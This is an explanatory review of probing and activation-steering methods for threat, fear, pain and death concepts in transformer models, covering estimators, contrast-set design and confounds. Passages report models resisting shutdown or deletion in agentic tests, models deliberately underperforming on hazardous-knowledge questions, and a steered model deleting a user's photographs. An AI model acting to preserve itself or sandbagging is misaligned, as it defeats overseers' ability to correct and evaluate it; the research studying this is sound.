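# Probes and activation steering for threat concepts in transformer language models

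## Threat as a direction in a model's activations

Probing and activation steering are two ways of studying what happens inside a language model. Both work on activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each piece of text at each stage of processing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the text has some property, such as describing a danger. Steering means changing the numbers while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. Most of this work assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation further along the direction represents the concept more strongly.

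Researchers have looked for directions in models' activations that correspond to threat, fear, pain, death and related concepts. Some simulate conflict between groups and want to check that the simulated people register a threat. Others ask whether models have states that function like pain, or why a model threatened with shutdown sometimes takes risky actions to avoid it.

### From tokens to the next word

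Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one, that is, an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line:

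new h = old h + attention update + feed-forward update

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it, which is why a vector that a researcher adds can reach the end of the network. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behavior. Individual numbers in the vector therefore aren't especially likely to have meanings of their own, which is one reason to look for directions instead.

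After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W h)

To score each possible next word, the model rescales h, the last state of the residual stream, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W. Researchers can multiply a direction by W to see which words it favours. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did this in *The Pain Axis* with a direction for pain that they had extracted from 25 open-weight models. It favoured *hurt*, *shame* and *worthless*, along with the Dutch and German words for pain. The words at the opposite end were *calm* and *relaxed*, but also *fear*.

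### Projection, probe, steering, ablation

The projection of an activation h on a direction v of length one is their dot product, found by multiplying h and v entry by entry and adding the results. This number serves as a score for the concept that v represents. In many studies, v comes from a difference of means, which is the average activation on texts that have the concept minus the average on texts that lack it.

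A probe turns activations into a prediction. It usually learns weights w and an offset b from labelled examples, then applies the sigmoid function σ to the weighted sum of the activations plus b, which gives a value between 0 and 1. A cruder method projects the activations onto a direction and applies a cut-off. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, for example, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) take the dot product of the activations and the direction at every token of a prompt, average the results and compare the average with a threshold.

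Steering adds a multiple c of v to the residual stream, and the remaining layers process the altered vector. Ablation removes only the part of h that lies along v. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula for ablation. The table shows a toy case with two numbers per vector instead of thousands, where h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0).

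| Operation | Formula | Result in the toy case |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | h · v | 3 |
| Probe | σ(w · h + b) | 0.88, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4 |
| Steering | h + c v | (5, 4), with c = 2 |
| Ablation | h − (h · v) v | (0, 4) |

The coefficient c means little by itself because activations differ in size across models and layers. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) therefore defines steering strength as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. At a strength of 0.6, the added vector is 60% as long as the average activation.

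Probes and activation steering predate the studies of threat. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted the activations for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference to a model's activations as it ran. Their wedding vector, added at the best layer, made GPT-2-XL mention weddings in over 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. In the same year, according to Bartoszcze and colleagues, Zou and colleagues asked models how much of a concept a text contained and took the main direction of difference between the activations for contrasting texts.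 Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged the differences over whole datasets of contrasting examples, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that many concepts correspond to directions in a model's activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in word vectors, *king* minus *queen* roughly equals *man* minus *woman*, as if a single direction represented gender. A 2022 paper led by Elhage popularised the current wording, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted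 two new papers containing the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Researchers commonly hold that a model can represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. If so, the concepts' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Projecting an activation onto a threat direction will then also pick up a little of other concepts whose directions overlap with it, and steering along the threat direction will affect those concepts too.

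Some researchers state a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which all or nearly all features are directions, while others state a weak version, in which only some are. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the general claim as the basis for steering, but notes that directions can drift between layers and are rarely quite independent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it a family of hypotheses. Lee and colleagues criticize how hard the hypothesis is to test. The strong version already has counterexamples, but the weak version is very hard to refute because it can still be true if linearity fails for one concept in one model. They want every claim of linearity to specify the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

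A probe's accuracy depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues cite a small transformer, trained on records of the board game Othello, that Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at detecting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% accurate at detecting whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The model represented the board relative to the player about to move rather than by color. A failed probe for "danger" might likewise mean that the model sorts dangers in some other way, such as by whom they concern.

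Theory gives limited support for assuming that a direction used to measure a concept can also be used to change it. According to Lee and colleagues, Park and colleagues (2024) distinguished three senses of linearity: pairs such as *king* and *queen* differ within a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They showed that the three agree given a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. But the proof covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding, and Turner and colleagues found steering most effective in the middle layers. Bigelow and colleagues say that nobody knows precisely why steering works.

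Some features need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that interventions on the circle affect how Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B work out problems such as which day comes two days after Monday. They define a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation or shift splits it into either independent parts or parts that never occur together. The circle is still linear in a looser sense, because it lies in a flat plane within the larger space, but no single direction can represent it.

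A position between two known points in activation space does not always have an intermediate meaning. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The output changed little near each day and quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. Mentioning a time of day shifted an activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing an activation along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Similarly, a separate test is needed to show that a model treats a projection halfway between "safe" and "deadly" as moderate danger.

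### What "threat" can mean

In everyday usage, "threat" overlaps with at least five other concepts. The sentences below all describe the same scene, so that only the concept changes.

| Concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Harm that may come | The river will reach the house by midnight. |
| Fear | A response to possible harm | She watched the water rise and could not stop shaking. |
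| Pain | Harm happening now | The beam has crushed my leg. |
| Death or termination | The end of a person or system | The old man drowned before dawn. |
| Hostility | Ill will towards others | He hoped the flood would take the neighbours. |
| High stakes | Much depends on the outcome | If she opens the wrong gate, the town goes under. |

Ordinary writing and research materials often mix danger, fear and pain. Tagliabue and colleagues carefully distinguish fear from pain, which they define as something happening now and "to me", as opposed to information that something bad may happen or is happening to somebody else. In their tests, conversations in which a user threatens to shut the model down scored 0.70 standard deviations above average on the fear direction and only 0.23 on the pain direction. This is consistent with the models processing a shutdown threat as future harm. But the sentences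 used to derive the fear direction describe "threat without harm", which puts danger and the response to it in one category, so the score cannot distinguish between them.

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) extract separate directions for realistic threats, which concern safety and resources, and symbolic threats, which concern values and traditions. They told some of their simulated townspeople, "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B", which asserts a feeling as well as a danger. The threat directions come from what a text describes. For hostility, the researchers instead instructed the model to respond to an encounter with or without hostility and subtracted the activations, so that direction comes from how the model is about to behave.

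The concept of death is harder to isolate when the threat is to the model itself. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that adding a "self-preservation" vector raised the rate of risky choices in models under survival pressure, and that subtracting it lowered the rate. The vector represents a disposition to protect oneself, which a model might have or lack regardless of how it represents death. *SurvAIval* (2026) comes closest to varying the stakes, but it measures behaviour, not activations. Across 15 models acting as agents, self-preservation blocked the threatened outcome in 24% of episodes when the agents faced permanent deletion and in 12% when they faced restriction. The difference varied widely across models; it was 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the high-stakes outcome is deletion, the comparison cannot separate the effect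 of higher stakes from the effect of facing termination.

### Predicting, changing and using a concept

If a direction in a model's activations separates threatening texts from harmless ones, saying that the model "represents threat" can mean three things. It can mean that the direction predicts the concept, because threatening texts have higher projections onto it. It can mean that adding the direction to the activations changes what the model writes or chooses. Or it can mean that the model relies on the direction when it handles danger without any intervention.

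A probe can predict well even when the network is untrained or when steering with the probe's direction has little effect. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through an untrained network's random layers cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%. Nguyen and colleagues built a probe that distinguishes test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) They then told the model to do badly on purpose on questions about hazardous knowledge, and tried to undo this by steering with directions from their probes. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They tried only a few steering strengths, so weak steering may be part of the explanation.

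Ferrara added the pain direction to Qwen2.5-32B and offered it a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, against 16% to 29% under a sadness direction. A probe could tell from the activations which of the two emotions he had injected, with at least 98% accuracy. Yet when he asked the model what had changed, it did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials. A claim that a model "uses" a direction therefore has to specify what the model uses it for. Because Ferrara added the vector himself, the result also does not show what the model does when a text moves its activations that way. Research on threat likewise has to distinguish whether a direction predicts the concept, changes what the model does, or is part of how the model deals with danger without intervention.

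## Choosing texts that isolate threat or death

A contrast set consists of the threatening texts and harmless controls used to compute a threat direction. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, so the choice of texts determines what the direction represents. If every threat text mentions a weapon and no control does, the direction may represent weapons.

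The additive picture of activations, with one vector c for each property of a text, makes this more precise. If a share p of the threat texts and a share q of the controls have a property, such as a friendly tone, it contributes (p − q) c to the difference of means v. Adding up all n properties gives:

v = (p₁ − q₁) c₁ + (p₂ − q₂) c₂ + … + (pₙ − qₙ) cₙ

A property cancels out only if it is equally common in both groups. If all the threat texts sound negative but only 60% of the controls do, 40% of the vector for negative tone stays in v. The formula is approximate because activations are at best roughly additive, but it helps predict what a set of controls will remove.

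One way to balance the groups is to use pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that expresses the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives an AI agent a recipe for building a direction from 25 such pairs. This is easy for gender, where "he" can replace "she", but harder for threat, which usually depends on a whole scene.

The choice of texts also matters for steering. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites analyses by Tan and colleagues (2024) suggesting that steering success often depends more on the dataset used to compute the steering vector than on the model.

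### Vignettes of threat between groups

Abdurahman and colleagues studied whether material or symbolic threats do more to drive groups into conflict. They used Mistral Small 24B Instruct to simulate a town of 25 characters divided into two groups. They chose this model because others, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, suppressed hostility or refused to produce it. They used the threat directions mainly to check that telling the characters they felt threatened had the intended effect on the model's activations.

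To extract the directions, the researchers wrote vignettes of one to three sentences in five categories. The examples here are shortened.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Realistic threat | Another group blocks a subway entrance and keeps your group off the trains. |
| Realistic control | Commuters from another community offer to escort your group between stops at night. |
| Symbolic threat | Activists petition to ban your group's morning chant from public transport. |
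| Symbolic control | Riders from elsewhere hold up a banner honoring your group's meditation. |
| Unrelated | A man looks at a bus timetable. |

The team wrote the first vignettes by hand, used a GPT model to produce variants with the same structure in other settings, and then checked the labels. They used 120 vignettes per category for extraction and another 300 for validation. Because both sets share the same structures, the validation shows that a direction works for new wordings and places, but not that it works for other kinds of danger, such as a flood or an illness.

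The matched controls have the drawback of being friendly rather than neutral. In the formula, friendliness has p = 0 and q = 1, so the direction is roughly threat minus friendliness, and a text could score higher just by being less friendly.

The unrelated scenes, which are neither hostile nor friendly, give a rough idea of the size of this problem. On the realistic-threat direction, the friendly controls averaged −1.43, and the threat vignettes scored 1.61 higher, at about 0.18. The paper lists the unrelated scenes at 0.93, but that figure has probably lost a minus sign. The paper also reports that the threat vignettes score 1.08 above the unrelated scenes, which is impossible if those scenes are at 0.93 but closely fits −0.93. With the sign corrected, the gap between the friendly and unrelated scenes is 0.50, nearly a third of the 1.61. If the printed figure is right, that gap is much larger.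 Some of the gap may come from topic, since the unrelated scenes do not mention groups.

### Sentences about pain and fear

Tagliabue and colleagues asked whether models represent pain separately from fear, sadness and general negativity, and whether this representation works as one would expect of pain. They studied 25 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Eleven are base models, trained only to predict text, and 14 were also trained to follow instructions.

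The core dataset has 200 sentences in ten categories of 20. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls, each of which shares one property with pain:

- fear (threat without harm)
- negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust
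- bad states of the world, such as decay or taxes
- bodily sensations that do not hurt, such as sunlight on the skin
- neutral statements, such as a train entering a station

In the main analyses, every sentence ends with "I feel:". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) quotes "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:" as an example of physical pain and "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:" as an example of fear. The researchers read the activations at the colon, where the model is about to name a feeling. Because all the sentences share this ending, it cannot by itself separate pain from fear, but it does make the fear direction partly a measure of the emotion the model expects to come next.

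The fear sentences also differ from the realistic-threat vignettes in when the harm happens. The person who hears footsteps has not been harmed yet, whereas in the published examples of realistic threat, the other group is already blocking the trains or forcing passengers off a bus. So directions from the two datasets could differ even in the same model.

This dataset isolates fear less well than it isolates pain. The pain direction comes from comparing all the pain sentences with all five kinds of control, three of which are negative in tone, so by the formula 40% of the vector for negative tone would remain. A later step removes the main directions of variation among the controls, which probably reduces this further. The fear direction comes from comparing the 20 fear sentences only with neutral ones. Fear sentences have a negative tone and excitement that neutral ones lack, and both would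 remain in full until that later step. The direction may still be useful, but a high score on it is weak evidence of fear in particular.

The researchers wrote two versions of the pain dataset. The rigid version uses a fixed template with matched verbs and lengths and changes only one or two key words between categories. The free version uses more natural sentences. In the unembedding, the pain direction from the rigid version favored physical words such as *torture*, *burning* and *excruciating*, with *safety* at the opposite end, whereas the direction from the free version favored a broader vocabulary of hurt and shame. The topic and the models were the same, so the difference comes from the sentences. The researchers mainly used the free version because it fits their broad definition of pain.

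They later added four more control sets: intense positive experiences, everyday statements, sadness, and a "numb" set. To test whether the direction represents pain or only injury, the numb sentences describe injuries but say the person feels no pain. In every model, the numb sentences scored below the pain sentences but above all the controls without injuries. Pain sentences averaged about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean of the core dataset, while numb sentences ranged from 0.4 below it to 0.3 above.

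This may be partly because a numb sentence describes the injury first and denies the pain near the end, so the model may not have fully processed the denial by the last token. When the researchers averaged over all tokens instead, the numb sentences moved closer to the other controls. The models mostly completed numb sentences with "nothing", but still gave "pain" about 50 times the probability it had after ordinary controls. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that injury is a minor confound, meaning an unwanted difference that could explain part of the result. Putting the denial at the start of the sentence would test their explanation more directly.

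### What else can differ between the groups

The table gives an invented example for each of seven common confounds. The poor control differs from the threat in the way named on the left, and the better control largely removes that difference.

| Confound | Threat | Poor control | Better control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The gunman is on the stairs. | The postman is on the stairs. | The gunman is behind bars. |
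| Topic | The river will flood our house. | Our team won on Saturday. | The river will stay below our house. |
| Negative tone | The landlord plans to burn us out. | The landlord plans to bring us flowers. | The landlord has left the hall filthy. |
| Arousal | The lion is charging at us! | The lion is asleep. | The cubs are racing over to play with us! |
| Grammatical person | Someone is hunting me. | Someone is expecting her. | Someone is expecting me. |
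| Length | A man with a crowbar is forcing our back door. | A friend is here. | A man with a key is opening our back door. |
| Negation | The ice will break. | The ice will not break. | The ice will hold. |

A good contrast set needs several kinds of control, because no single one removes every confound. For example, the text with the gunman behind bars keeps the word "gunman" but moves the scene to a prison, and "hold" replaces "break" along with the negation.

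Vocabulary is especially hard to control. Barenholtz tested how well words alone separate pain from its controls. He represented each sentence by the average of its static word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. This average ignores word order, but it still separated pain from controls in the free version with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.73 for counting keywords and 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. Much of the separation is therefore possible without working out what a sentence means as a whole.

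Banning the name of a concept still leaves related words that can identify it. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, led by Sofroniew, in which the model wrote stories about emotions without using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. One story about desperation featured a man who faced arrest and had lost his job and his wife. It omitted the word "desperate" but included many words that often occur near it. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors distinguished each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. Threat stories without the word "danger" would likewise still mention knives, screams and locked doors. Using those words in harmless scenes as well is a stronger control than banning a few of them.

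If the controls come from ordinary text, a probe may detect a text's topic rather than threat or death. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) compared 200 social media posts about self-harm with 200 posts that annotators had marked as free of all sensitive content, such as one praising a performance in a game. A direction derived from these posts could represent self-harm, mental health, distress or sensitive topics in general. The probes' errors fit this concern. False alarms were mostly posts campaigning for mental health, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis. The probes tended to miss self-harm posts with figurative language, legal or news contexts, or references to pop culture.

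Arousal, or emotional intensity, is separate from whether a text is pleasant. A charging lion and a winning goal are both exciting. Tagliabue and colleagues used a set of intense positive experiences to check that their direction did not simply measure excitement, and pain scored differently from these experiences in every model. Averaged word vectors were much worse at making this distinction, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.71. This comparison is better evidence that the models go beyond vocabulary than the separation from the original controls. Neither of the two studies reports a similar check for its threat or fear direction.

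Grammatical person can greatly affect how sentences score on a direction. On the pain direction from the free version, pain sentences averaged 0.84 in the first person and −0.07 in the third, and the third-person score was lower in all 25 models. Tagliabue and colleagues also built the direction from four sets of static word vectors. In three of the four, the third-person score was higher or about the same, so the pronouns alone probably don't explain the drop. "She is in danger" may therefore score much lower than "I am in danger" on a direction extracted from the first-person sentence. Abdurahman and colleagues kept grammatical person constant by addressing every vignette to "you", but this leaves untested whether their direction also works for threats to others.

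Length is easier to check. Abdurahman and colleagues describe their vignettes as closely matched, and the published examples of realistic threat are close in length. The two threats have 20 words each, and their controls have 20 and 21. The two examples of symbolic threat, however, have 25 words each, while their controls have 18 and 20. Two examples per category are too few to show a general imbalance, but the full set of vignettes is public, so anyone can count the rest.

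Negation can also be useful, because it allows a text to mention a danger while denying it. The statements that Abdurahman and colleagues gave their simulated characters either assert or deny threats from Group B. On the realistic-threat direction, statements asserting only a realistic threat averaged 0.62, and statements denying both kinds of threat averaged −0.64. So the direction responds to more than the presence of words like "safety" and "threat". But the denials also contain reassuring words such as "confident" and "trust", and reassuring texts would score lower anyway because the direction was built with friendly controls. Plain denials without reassurance would be a better test.

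### An illustrative contrast set for death

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to isolate the concept of death with matched controls. The closest studies use probes to predict related concepts, such as self-harm. In the self-harm study, most of the controls differ in topic, and a post can be about self-harm without being about death.

*Concept Incongruence* (Bai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a linear probe could detect from Llama-3.1-8B's activations that a named person is dead. The probe was nearly 100% accurate on prompts requesting information about the person and about 85% accurate on prompts instructing the model to play them. Whether someone is dead is a fact about them, which the model could store much as it stores their nationality.

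A second experiment by Bai and colleagues comes closer to matched pairs. They asked about the same person in a year before or after the person's death, so the two prompts differed only in the year. The probes did worst for years close to the death, which they take as a sign that the model does not represent the year of death precisely. Larger gaps may also have been easier because the probes could use the date itself. The people in the study died between 1890 and 1993, so a prompt set 30 years after a death usually has a later date than one set 30 years before.

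In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a probe predicted deaths among cancer patients with an average AUROC of 0.86 across 11 cancers. Both groups of texts describe people with cancer, which controls for topic. But the label depends on what happened to the patient later, so the probe may rely on signs of severe illness. It would then be estimating risk, which need not involve the direction that distinguishes "dead" from "asleep".

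The following contrast set is an illustration and has not been tried on a model. Its sentences differ only in the last word.

| Sentence | What it shares with death |
|---|---|
| The nurse reported the old man dead. | (the target) |
| The nurse reported the old man asleep. | Stillness |
| The nurse reported the old man absent. | No longer being there |
| The nurse reported the old man injured. | Bodily harm |
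| The nurse reported the old man unconscious. | Stillness and bodily harm |

Pooling sleep, absence and injury sentences in equal numbers would only partly remove what each shares with death. Bodily harm is present in every death sentence but in only a third of these controls, so two thirds of the bodily-harm vector would remain in the direction. The same goes for stillness. Using "unconscious" as the only control removes both but leaves in permanence, which may be acceptable because permanence is arguably part of what death means. A researcher could also compute a separate direction for each control and compare the directions.

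Idioms need a different design. "The horse is dead" and "The battery is dead" share the crucial word, but one is about an animal and the other about a device. Adding "The horse is old" and "The battery is old" makes it possible to subtract one difference from another:

(dead horse − old horse) − (dead battery − old battery)

One contrast takes the difference in activations between "The horse is dead" and "The horse is old", then subtracts the same difference for a battery. If activations are additive, the horse, the battery and the words "dead" and "old" all cancel, leaving literal death minus the idea of a battery without charge. The same design works for "The engineer killed the intruder" and "The engineer killed the process", with "watched" as the alternative verb. When the process is the language model itself, it is unclear whether "kill" is an idiom, so it is better to leave such sentences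 out of the contrast set and score them afterwards.

To compare one's own death with another's, the design needs four more sentences: "I will die tonight", "I will leave tonight", "He will die tonight" and "He will leave tonight". The difference between dying and leaving in the first person, minus the same difference in the third, shows whether the model represents the speaker's death differently from another person's. All four sentences are in the future tense because people often write that somebody else has died, but outside fiction they write about their own death almost only as something to come. In ordinary text, one's own death is therefore usually a threat and another's is often an event, so a contrast set that didn't control for tense would mix the difference between self and other with the difference between threat and event. "I'm dead" can't be used as a first-person sentence about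 a death that has happened, since it often means that the writer is laughing.

A real set would need dozens of scenes besides the nurse and the old man, with some held back for testing. The test should also include deaths described without the usual words, such as "The nurse drew the sheet over his face", and survival described with them, such as "He nearly died, but he is home now". A direction for death should produce a high score for the sentence about the sheet and a low one for the sentence about the dead battery, including in scenes not used to extract it.

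## Computing the direction and choosing its layer

A researcher runs each text through the model and saves the residual stream after every layer. A 12-token sentence in a 32-layer model yields 384 vectors. The researcher then reduces these to one vector per sentence at each layer, either by keeping one token's vector or by combining several. From these vectors the researcher computes a candidate direction at every layer and picks a layer, ideally by testing each candidate on sentences not used to compute it. Researchers who make these choices differently can get different directions from the same texts and model.

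### Three estimators

As a simplified example, suppose two threat texts have the three-number activations (3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 2), and their matched controls have (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 2).

The difference of means, which both Abdurahman and colleagues and Tagliabue and colleagues use, subtracts the average control activation from the average threat activation:

v = (1/n) Σ hᵢ⁺ − (1/m) Σ hⱼ⁻

Here h⁺ stands for the n threat activations and h⁻ for the m control activations. In the example, the threat average is (4, 1, 1) and the control average is (1, 2, 1), so v = (3, −1, 0). When the texts come in pairs, v is also the average difference within pairs.

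Another estimator, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes alongside the difference of means, relies on principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. The researcher computes the difference dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ for each pair and looks for the direction u of length one that makes the squared projections as large as possible:

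u = the unit vector that maximizes Σ (u · dᵢ)²

The differences in the example are (2, 0, 0) and (4, −2, 0). The result is proportional to (3, −1.24, 0), which is close to the difference of means but tilted towards the second pair's difference, because squaring gives larger differences more weight.

This estimator has two pitfalls. Standard software subtracts the average difference before computing components, which removes what the threat texts have in common. In the example, this gives (3, −3, 0), the direction along which the two pairs differ from each other. Swapping threat and control in a random half of a large set of pairs avoids the problem, because the average difference is then close to zero. The formula also does not distinguish u from −u, so the researcher has to check which of the two points toward threat.

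Logistic regression trains a probe and takes its weights w as the direction. It chooses w and the offset b to minimize

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ (w · hᵢ + b))) + λ |w|²

where y is 1 for threats and −1 for controls. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the term with λ keeps the weights small. If λ is zero and the groups are separable, the weights grow without limit, but their direction settles on the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. In the example this is (3, 0, 0). The text at (5, 1, 2) has no effect on the result because it is far from the boundary.

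| Estimator | Direction, scaled to start with 3 |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | (3, −1, 0) |
| First component of the paired differences | (3, −1.24, 0) |
| The same, after subtracting the average | (3, −3, 0) |
| Logistic regression with no penalty | (3, 0, 0) |

### Why the estimators disagree

Some disagreement is unsurprising with only four texts, but the difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions even with unlimited data. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how this can happen when a concept's direction overlaps with another feature's. The paper discusses probes that detect true statements, but its argument also applies to threat.

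Suppose threat adds (2, 0) to an activation and excitement adds (3, 3), and half of the texts in each group are exciting. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the threat direction, but it classifies poorly because excitement also raises the score. Logistic regression without a penalty finds the direction (1, −1), along which excitement does not change the score.

| Text | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, −1) |
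|---|---|---|---|
| Calm threat | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Exciting threat | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| Calm control | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Exciting control | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

On (1, 0), the exciting control scores higher than the calm threat, so no cut-off can separate the groups. The direction (1, −1) separates them perfectly, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction in which threat moves an activation. The direction that best sorts texts therefore need not be the one that represents the concept.

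If excitement is also more common among the threats, the difference of means is wrong too. When three of four threats and one of four controls are exciting, the difference of means is (3.5, 1.5), which tilts 23 degrees towards excitement. Logistic regression still gives (1, −1), because the calm threats and exciting controls let it tell the features apart. Neither estimator recovers (1, 0), so switching between them only changes the error. Balancing the contrast set removes it.

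The two estimators are closely related. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations within the groups:

w = Σ⁻¹ v

This correction shrinks v along directions in which texts of the same group vary a lot, such as excitement in the example. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, logistic regression finds the corrected direction. They apply the correction only when testing a probe on the kind of statement it was built from. For other kinds they use v itself, because the correction depends on how features vary in the original dataset.

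In their tests on true and false statements, the difference of means classified less accurately than logistic regression on LLaMA-2-7B but about as well on the 13B and 70B versions. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared the estimators on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their three tasks was detecting high stakes, a concept closer to threat than truth is. On real conversations unlike the training texts, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.774 and the difference of means reached 0.737, but the difference of means was better for steering.

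### Which tokens to read

A token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "The man at the door has a knife", the activation at "man" contains no information about the knife. Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole sentence, which is a reason to read that one. But the model also uses it to predict the next word, so it partly reflects what is likely to follow.

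Averaging over all tokens makes the result less dependent on how the text ends, but also includes tokens from before the danger appears. For a fixed direction, averaging the activations and then projecting gives the same score as projecting each token and then averaging.

A third option is to learn which tokens matter. An attention probe has a query vector q that gives each token t a weight, and it classifies the weighted average of the activations:

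aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

pooled h = Σ aₜ hₜ

Training adjusts q and the classifier's weights together. If q comes to give more weight to words for danger, "knife" may count for more than the other seven words combined. Training q as well makes the result depend more on the training run. Bajwa and Poesio averaged the scores of three runs.

The best method seems to depend on where the evidence is in the text. In the high-stakes data, a typical pair has one user asking for help because a dam may fail and another asking for ideas for a park. The stakes depend on the whole situation, and on the unfamiliar conversations the probes that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774, while both last-token probes scored about 0.69.

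For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the order was reversed. The replies shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer, such as the country in which a city lies. The last-token difference-of-means probe was the best on a new subject, arithmetic (AUROC 0.879), and the two probes that averaged over tokens came last. The attention probe stayed competitive because it could learn to put more weight on the answer, which received 38% of the total in one example.

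Research on threat uses both kinds of data. The example sentences about the nurse and the old man differ only in the last word, so the last token would be a natural choice. In a vignette about a blocked subway entrance, the evidence is spread over 20 words, so averaging or attention might work better. Reporting results for more than one method would be worthwhile, because a direction that separates the groups only at the final token may depend on how the texts end.

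Tagliabue and colleagues compared their sentences with no added ending, with "I feel" and with "I feel:". The averages over all tokens were similar across the three versions, but the groups were easiest to separate at the final token when the sentence ended in "I feel:", so the main analyses use that ending.

Researchers can also exclude tokens that carry no information. In the high-stakes data, Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat-format markers, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and were identical in both groups. In their deception data, the same truncated fact follows a system prompt describing either an honest or a deceptive assistant. They used only the fact's activations, because a probe given the system prompt's activations could simply detect the word "deceptive". The fact's activations can still contain information from the prompt, but only what the model carried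 forward while processing the fact.

### Choosing a layer

Scores on the texts used to compute a direction don't reliably show which layer is best. An activation in Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions. With only 200 sentences, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random, so every layer would appear to represent threat.

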